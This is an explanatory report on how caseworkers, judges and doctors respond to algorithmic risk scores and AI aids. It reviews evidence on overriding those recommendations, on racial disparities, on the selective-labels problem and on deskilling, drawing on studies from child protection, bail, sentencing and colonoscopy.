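When someone in Allegheny County reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given these workers a score. Two models use county records, including those on welfare, health and criminal justice, to estimate whether each child will be reported again and whether the county will place the child outside the home. The worker sees the highest result for any child in the report, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, the worker can still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

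Some time after the launch, the county found that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports where the worker had a real choice.

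Workers screened in 66 per cent of the reports that carried the mandatory label and overrode it in the rest. Where the label was there only because of the fault, they overrode it in 43 per cent of reports. They were somewhat more likely to override the label when it was wrong, even though every override needed a supervisor's approval, but the other 57 per cent of these mislabelled reports still led to an investigation.

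Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, against around 30 per cent of the others. Social workers then visited the families who had been screened in, and opened a case for more than half of those whose true score was higher and 15 per cent of the rest. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real problems.

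The same pattern could appear if workers ignored the tool. They still had the call and the county's records, including the correct entries that the fault had turned into zeros. A worker who never looked at the score would often have agreed with the correct one, since it drew on much of the same information. But the workers' decisions changed when the tool arrived. Before, they screened in 58 per cent of the reports that would have earned the mandatory label under the correct calculation, and afterwards they screened in 71 per cent. The rate for all reports stayed at around 45 per cent, probably because the county investigates as many as it can. The tool changed which families the workers chose, but they still used other information to decide.

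Workers did not correct inflated scores in the same way, except at the top of the scale. Uneven blame could explain this, since screening in a doubtful report is the cautious choice. But research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues makes that explanation less certain. It studied judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained clerical mistakes. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Fear of being blamed if a violent offender reoffended would have pushed them towards harsher sentences.

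The fault was an accident, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions to learn why the workers did fairly well. They point to the workers' access to the original records and time to inspect them, and also mention that the tool did not explain its scores. Explanations might have exposed the false zeros or persuaded workers not to look further. An agency that gave its staff the score without the records would have little reason to expect the same result.

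### Whose cases staff override

Officials can override recommendations at different rates for different groups of people, as well as for right and wrong recommendations. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs, which may be stereotypes.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both selective adherence and automation bias in experiments first reported in 2021. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Automation bias would have made the first group follow the prediction more than the second, but the experiment found no evidence of this. A second experiment repeated the result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow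 the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the expert, so it seems to come from how people take advice of any kind.

The participants had no caseload to get through and no supervisor to persuade, so the experiments are a fair test of automation bias on its own but a weak guide to how often officials defer at work. Officials without automation bias could still confirm nearly everything if they faced the incentives in the fourth row of the model.

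There is some evidence of selective adherence in real decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on pretrial hearings in the United States in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so white defendants benefited more from those ratings. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the mandatory label more readily for Black children.

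A second group of researchers, led by Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton, asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if nobody had overridden the tool. They published their first answer in 2022, then repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) after the county sent them a corrected dataset. Both versions cover reports from 2016 to 2018 in which workers had a choice.

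| Share of children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, first analysis | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool, first analysis | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The "tool alone" scenario is hypothetical and assumes that the county would have investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk and no others. On the corrected data, the workers investigated fewer children overall than the tool alone would have, which by itself could narrow a gap measured in percentage points. But the relative difference was also smaller. The tool alone would have screened in Black children 36 per cent more often than white children, and the workers did so 16 per cent more often.

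Workers kept the tool from widening the racial disparity in screening, but they hardly reduced the disparity in their own earlier decisions. Before the tool arrived, they had screened in 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. Preventing a wider gap is still a considerable effect for staff whom the tool was supposed to guide. It is unclear whether their decisions were also more accurate than the tool's. The tool was more accurate by 4.5 points in the first analysis and less accurate by 2 points in the second, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way.

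*Better Together?* (2025), a more recent field experiment, compares child protection decisions made with and without access to a risk score. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. If workers had followed the score selectively, those who held a stereotype would have disregarded a low score for a Black child, and the disparity would have stayed or grown. The researchers suggest that a low score may instead have prompted workers to compare the child with other low-risk children. They also found that the workers were culturally sensitive and wanted greater equality, and they leave open whether staff with other beliefs or training would respond similarly.

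### How staff describe their own choices

For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Thea Snow, a researcher at the Centre for Public Impact, interviewed thirteen practitioners in children's services about three tools, one in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it. The numbers add up to more than thirteen because some people did more than one of these things. "I'm not going to take what the tool says as gospel", one practitioner told her.

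Officials who combined the tool's output with their own judgement usually understood what data it used and admitted that people make mistakes too. Several had been able to suggest changes to the tool. Officials who ignored it tended to know little about how it worked and expected it to be perfect. One of them had visited a school about a child whom the tool had flagged as high-risk and learned that the child had died.

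In interviews like these, people may describe themselves as more independent than they are. The one practitioner who deferred said early on that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and had no worries about, and she answered that she would investigate at once. Snow suspects the practitioner was being cautious rather than trusting the tool. Snow found no worker who had dismissed a report against her own judgement because the score was low, which would have been a clearer case of deference. Two of the four sites had not yet started using their tool in everyday work, so some answers were predictions.

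*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing cases in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but took notice of very high and very low ones. When their decision differed from the score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history and on particular risk factors, and that it did not account for context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. Eiermann and colleagues also found no principled resistance to the tool, which mostly seems to have made little difference to the caseworkers' decisions.

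The field evidence against widespread deference comes largely from child protection in the United States, where staff discuss difficult cases with colleagues and can consult their own records. Their working conditions are very different from those of a Polish clerk with a questionnaire and a profile that was hard to change. The conditions in child protection may not last, either. Some of Snow's interviewees feared that deference would become a problem once the tools were established. Call workers in Allegheny County had learned to read the records before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would catch the same mistakes.

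## Was the human judgement better than the system's?

An official who defers to a score makes a worse decision only if her own would have been better. Perlman's question about the comparison therefore applies to single decisions as well as whole institutions. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and the experts have usually done worse. More recent field studies of judges and child protection workers have produced less one-sided results.

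### The case against the expert

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well trained experts and simple formulas predicted outcomes, such as who would do well at college or break parole. The formulas did as well as the experts or better in almost every study. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

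One advantage of a formula is that it gives a fact the same weight every time. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, and "bias" to mean errors that lean in one direction. They cite a study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same sixteen hypothetical offenders. All the judges chose prison in only three cases. They had all read the same facts, so the facts cannot explain the variation.

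Statisticians often measure error as the average squared distance from the right answer, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Suppose the right cut to a claimant's benefit is 10 per cent, and three officers would choose 5, 10 and 15 per cent. Their average is right, so they have no bias, and their error of about 16.7 is all noise. Software that always cuts the benefit by 13 per cent has a bias of 3 and no noise, so its error is 9. The software is better on this measure, even though it gets every case wrong and one officer gets hers right.

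An agency can also correct one bad rule more easily than the habits of a hundred officers. But until somebody corrects the rule, the mistake affects everyone it is applied to, as it did under Robodebt.

Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula predicts very well whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The hospital stay of the claimant whose form was late is the same kind of fact. But people also overrule formulas because of facts that don't justify it, so overrides are worth having only if staff can recognise the facts that do.

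### The outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to find out how often officials get this right. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants before trial and jails the other 30. The court soon learns which of the 70 failed to return, but never learns how many of the 30 would have come back. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) call this the selective-labels problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, meaning that the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

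A judge may have jailed a man for threatening a witness in the corridor, which his record does not show. A researcher who assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same records would then make the judge look needlessly harsh and the algorithm look better than it is.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used about 758,000 bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. The law there required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the judges and the algorithm had the same official aim.

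The method relies on judges who differ in leniency but see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and let the algorithm choose 10 of them to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, it chose better than the strict judge.

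This method can only test the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judge did. For their main results, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They calculated that the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These figures come from a simulation in which no judge could overrule the algorithm.

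### Judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, Review of Economic Studies, 2025) examines judges who could see an algorithm's recommendations and overruled some of them. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes, as Kleinberg and colleagues did.

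*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The paper found suggestive evidence that they made more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. Some cases did warrant an override, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, but most of the judges in this city were poor at identifying them.

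Outside pressure did not make judges better at these decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges had probably not learned anything new about defendants in those weeks, but being blamed for a bad release had become more damaging to them.

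### A trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial can deal with part of the selective-labels problem without any assumption about jailed defendants. As an invented example, suppose a judge receives 1,000 cases with a risk score and 1,000 without one, assigned at random. Let *N* be the number of defendants in each group who would not offend if released. *N* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because the assignment was random.

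| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Released and did not offend | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Held but would not have offended | *N* − 560 | *N* − 590 | −30 |

The court can count the first two rows. Nobody can count the false positives in the third row, but *N* cancels out when the two groups are compared. The judge made 40 fewer mistakes with the score.

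Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the person go without paying a deposit. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

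Without seeing the recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in about 30 per cent of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly reduce mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found suggestive differences by sex. The score may have helped women avoid needlessly harsh decisions, and it seemed to make the judge stricter with men it rated risky.

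No defendant in the trial had his case decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the score would have done. The range was fairly narrow because the missing outcomes mattered only where the score favoured a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, which happened in 7 to 9 per cent of cases. Using the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and to more mistakes overall for new violent crime. Llama 3, a large language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

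The comparison between judge and formula depends heavily on where the formula sets its threshold, so these results may not contradict the bail studies that favour algorithms. In the group without the score, the formula recommended cash bail in 36.5 per cent of cases and the judge imposed it in 25.2 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of all cases led to a new violent crime, so almost any stricter system would produce more false positives. The same score with a higher threshold might have done better. The trial also appears to have tested a single judge, as *Better Together?* points out, and that judge may resemble the 10 per cent of judges in the other city more than the 90 per cent.

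### Scores in sentencing

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a score that Virginia gives to judges sentencing people for certain felonies. They compared similar defendants who differed in whether judges used the score or in which side of its cut-off they fell on. This avoids guessing what each prisoner would have done if free. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, the judges seemed to use the score less.

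Part of the explanation was that judges systematically treated young defendants leniently, although they received high risk scores because young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long regarded young people as less to blame for what they do, so a lenient judge may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that reduced blame mattered more. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count that leniency as a mistake, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason.

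Bail in New York was a clearer test because the law gave judges one aim. Even so, an accurate prediction improves decisions only if judges use it well. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, treats a tool's accuracy, its performance against human predictions and its effect on judges as separate questions. It concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

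### When a score helped caseworkers

The most encouraging results come from child protection. In *Better Together?* (latest version February 2026), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the trial randomised whether the teams could see a score for each household. It covered 4,681 children.

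The score, from 1 to 20, estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not include the new allegation, which was read aloud to the team before they looked at the score. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

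Child protection also has a selective-labels problem, because an agency learns about abuse mainly by visiting families. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated. They combined six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations. Admissions involving injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, although a difference that large would arise about seven times in a hundred if the tool had no effect. Grimon and Mills chose the six types of visit in advance, but not the index.

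The teams achieved this without obeying the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they saw it, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. Their decisions did change in other ways. The children they chose not to investigate later suffered somewhat less harm when the teams had seen a score, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Their notes also mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often.

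Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some searching through old records, which let them concentrate on the new allegation. Almost all the benefits came from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes. This result favours the "enablement" side of the debate over automation and discretion.

State law ruled out testing whether the algorithm would have done better alone. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse must get an investigation, however low the score, while a child with a long history should not get one if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills instead calculated a best case for the algorithm. They assumed that if workers investigated a child whom the algorithm would have passed over, that child would have been no worse off without the visit. Even then, teams with the score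 did slightly better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference could be due to chance.

The trial is therefore better evidence for giving workers a score than for preferring workers to the algorithm. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to them more. An earlier version of the study reported that access to the score clearly narrowed differences in harm between groups. After Grimon and Mills corrected a fault in the statistical test, they could not rule out chance for that result either.

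### Need, benefit and the right moment to depart from a rule

Even when a risk score correctly identifies the child most likely to come to harm, a visit might help another child more. For example, a family with a score of 20 may have been investigated last month, and a second investigation may add little. Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers took this into account.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models the conflict between need and benefit mathematically. An agency's rule awards a housing place to the neediest household, but the caseworker can see that a less needy household would benefit more. She can override the rule only a limited number of times, because places are scarce and supervisors tolerate only so many exceptions.

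The best strategy is to override when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later. Suppose an official has one override for the next two cases. In one office, half the cases offer no gain and half offer a gain of 4. The expected gain from waiting is 2, so she should override in the first case whenever it offers a gain. In another office, half the cases offer no gain, 40 per cent offer a gain of 1 and 10 per cent offer a gain of 16. The expected gain from waiting is again 2, but she should now override in the first case only if it offers a gain of 16, which happens one time in ten.

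Multiplying every gain by a hundred would not change how often she overrides in either office. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. The override rate depends on the distribution's shape, especially on how common very large gains are. A low override rate may therefore also mean that a worker is waiting for the rare case in which an override prevents a disaster.

The model assumes that the override serves the greater total benefit, but real caseworkers have to consider whether total benefit should decide who gets the place. Some people would give it to the neediest household even if that household gained less from it. Even with better predictions of how much each household would gain, a caseworker would still have to decide how much weight to give to need.

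Pokharel and colleagues also examined records from homelessness services in St Louis between 2008 and 2014, where caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no scoring tool, so the researchers reconstructed their usual practice from 34 facts about each household and counted departures from it as overrides. For each household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that workers would override the usual practice to send someone to a shelter fell by about 5 per cent. The workers seem to have adjusted their overrides to the places available. But the reconstruction may be wrong about some households, and the researchers did not measure whether the overrides did any good.

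### Noticing that the plan no longer fits

Generative models, by contrast, can read the caseworker's notes as well as the coded history. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested this with a child welfare agency in a large Canadian city. The agency worried that some families stayed under its supervision for too long. Caseworkers there write a service plan with specific activities, such as learning to control anger, and record their dealings with the family in notes.

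The researchers used Llama 3.1, a small language model they could run without sending confidential data elsewhere, to classify whether each note showed work or progress on a planned activity. One researcher read the same 6,031 notes from 100 cases and consulted two colleagues at the agency about doubtful ones. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

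| Length of case | Simple agreement | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% |

Some of the mistakes were technical. The model did not connect a hospital's initials and the name of a psychiatric form with a plan for mental health treatment. The researchers had removed people's names, which made it harder to tell which parent a note was about. The study tested only one small model, and a larger one with better information might well avoid such errors.

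Other difficulties would remain. In one family, the plan required the agency to find a mediator for the separated parents, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating herself. The researchers had to discuss whether this counted as progress. The agency's managers might say that it did not, because mediation was outside her job, while a caseworker might see it as part of keeping the family's trust. A model's label could match either view, but neither was undisputedly correct.

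In the longest cases, the plan often went out of date. A parent who was supposed to work on talking calmly with a child might be put under house arrest and be unable to visit. Caseworkers then dealt with the new problem, sometimes long before anyone rewrote the plan. A system that measured their work against the old goals could make a sensible change look like neglect. Moon and colleagues still see a use for language models in finding relevant notes and flagging cases that have drifted from their plans, as long as workers decide what the drift means.

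### Which decisions are worth keeping in human hands

The case for automating a decision is strongest when the decision depends on one agreed outcome, the records contain most of the relevant facts, and officials treat similar cases very differently. Predicting whether a defendant will return to court comes close to meeting these conditions. Most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made such decisions worse when they overrode the algorithm, so restricting their discretion might do the public little harm. But it would also restrict the tenth of judges who did better than the algorithm. A court could try to give only those judges more discretion, but the selective-labels problem makes them hard to identify from ordinary records.

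Public institutions lose more by replacing people with software when a decision requires a choice between aims. Sentencing is one example, because courts consider blame as well as risk. Another is deciding how much to cut a benefit in Finland, where the cut must still leave the recipient with a dignified life. An agency can build a balance of aims into a formula, but then the formula's designers have made the choice for everyone. Even the Wisconsin comparison depends on such a choice. On the risk of missing court, the data clearly show that the judge did better than the score only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release.

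The loss is also considerable where the important fact emerges only when someone listens. The Colorado workers knew what the caller had alleged, but the score did not include it. A hearing can reveal a fact that no form covers, and it lets the person dispute the file. Being able to object has some value even if the decision stays the same, because the official has to answer the objection. None of the trials measured that value.

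The strongest field studies come from American courts and child protection agencies, and they provide little direct evidence about benefits offices. A model might well predict better than an officer whether the claimant with the late form will be late again. But under the regulation, the decision depends on whether she had good cause this time. Someone has to hear her explanation, check it and decide whether it is good enough.

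## Do staff lose their skill when a system does the judging?

An officer needs practice to judge whether a claimant had good cause for submitting a form late, and she gets less of it when software settles most of these cases. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the same problem among operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automated the tasks they could and left operators with the rest, which mostly meant watching the system and taking over when it failed. An operator who takes over is usually facing an unusual situation, so he needs more skill than average, but he has had less practice than operators had before automation.

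### Three routes to deskilling

An agency can lose skill when its trained staff stop practising. Bainbridge noted that people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and that an experienced operator who has only been watching a system may, in effect, have become inexperienced. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to hand over a task may be reasonable even though the decisions together reduce the skill.

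Watching a system make judgements is a poor way to practise making them. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A benefits officer could probably type a reason for confirming a recommendation just as inattentively.

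Newcomers may never acquire the skill, because the software handles the easy cases they would have learned from. Bainbridge thought that such skill develops only when people use it and find out whether it worked, so a classroom course is a weak substitute. She mentioned a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. At the Dutch Social Insurance Bank, where the computer made most child benefit decisions, a recruit would have had few routine cases to learn on. An agency may not notice this loss, because it has no earlier record of the recruit's competence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer junior staff, which would mean that fewer people start learning at all.

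Colleagues may also stop discussing cases. An officer unsure about a two-night hospital stay might once have asked a colleague, and both would have learned something about how the office treats such claims. Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to erode expertise partly by isolating colleagues from one another. This is plausible, but no study found for this report measures the effect on officials' skill. Colleagues can also keep discussing cases after software is introduced, as the Colorado child protection teams did when they had a risk score.

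### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of the doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

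*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before and after clinics introduced it. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The nineteen doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

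The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors might have found less because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months. They might have changed their habits instead.

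The patients examined after the introduction were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought other differences between the patients probably remained. She also pointed out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection fell furthest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates in the first period could explain this.

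Two further results make a loss of skill less certain. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues is hard to reconcile with a genuine loss. However, these growths are the most conspicuous, so even an inattentive doctor might notice them. On days when the software was on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, no better than the doctors' unaided rate before it was introduced. A heavier workload could have lowered the rate both on those days and on days without the software.

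Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that if unaided doctors get worse once they are used to the software, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will overstate its benefit. In a later reply to letters about their study, three of the researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

### A trial that found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

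| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Six of the thirteen individual rates had fallen, five had risen and two had stayed about the same.

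The results do not flatly contradict the Polish ones, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marks could recover her old way of looking within weeks.

The Norwegian trial had no comparison group that never used AI. Its inexperienced doctors gained about seventeen months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

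### What is known about officials

No comparable measurement has been found for caseworkers, tax officials, police officers or teachers, or for civil servants who use generative AI. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers who rely on a capable assistant may gradually lose their skills, but it argues by analogy with other research. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites studies on officials' need to learn new skills as public services go digital, but that need does not show that they have lost their old ones.

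The Wisconsin bail trial comes closest to testing whether staff lose their skill, because the judge saw a risk score in some cases and not in others. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) examines whether seeing the score in earlier cases affected the judge's later decisions. It found no sign of this, but acknowledges that its test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

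The colonoscopy results may not apply to a benefits office. An endoscopist has to spot a shape in a moving picture, which depends heavily on attention. An officer deciding whether a claimant had good cause has to question the claimant, judge whether the explanation is believable and apply a vague rule to it. Those abilities might fade more slowly, or the officer might be slower to notice that they had faded, since she gets no laboratory report showing what she missed.

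### What people can do after the help has gone

Controlled experiments test the effect more directly, though mostly on learners. Fan reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who could use a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and students who used it did not do detectably worse in the exam than students without AI.

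Trained adults can also learn less when they use AI to learn something new. Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz than those who worked without it, and did not finish their tasks significantly faster. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who asked the AI for solutions.

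In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles and could ask a simulated assistant for help during one phase. People used help more when it was cheaper, and those who used it did worse once it was no longer available. But the number of requests seemed to matter less than how much reasoning people still did themselves.

People can also learn from assistance. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains when they worked alone. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been stronger learners to begin with. Kumar and colleagues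 avoided this problem by assigning the roles. Their 968 participants practised responding to people with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and their performance improved by 0.98 standard deviations across most of the qualities measured.

Not every experiment finds a change in skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI assistance helped at the time but had no detectable effect on later unaided performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on their own use of AI did about as well on an unaided test as people who had never had AI, so the feedback seems to have prevented a loss of skill but not improved it.

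These experiments make the second route to deskilling credible, since a recruit who copies the system's answers is in much the same position as the mathematics students. They are weaker evidence about officials with twenty years' experience. Most also tested assistants that produce the answer, and a caseworker given a risk score has more thinking left to do than one given a finished refusal letter.

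### Skills an agency can afford to lose

Losing some skills does little harm. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which professionals practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus on other work instead. They compare this with the use of calculators and autopilots. They consider it unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need if the tool is unavailable, impaired or misleading.

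A Finnish benefits officer can probably stop calculating payments by hand safely, as long as somebody can check the program's arithmetic. Losing the ability to recognise an unreasonable benefit cut would be riskier, because nobody else may notice the mistake. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but a wrong decision about a claimant often looks like any other decision. Colleen Taylor recognised the fault in Robodebt because she knew the old way of checking debts. A recruit who had known only the new system might have missed it. In content moderation, losing skill could also make the software worse, because classifiers learn from labels based on moderators' decisions.

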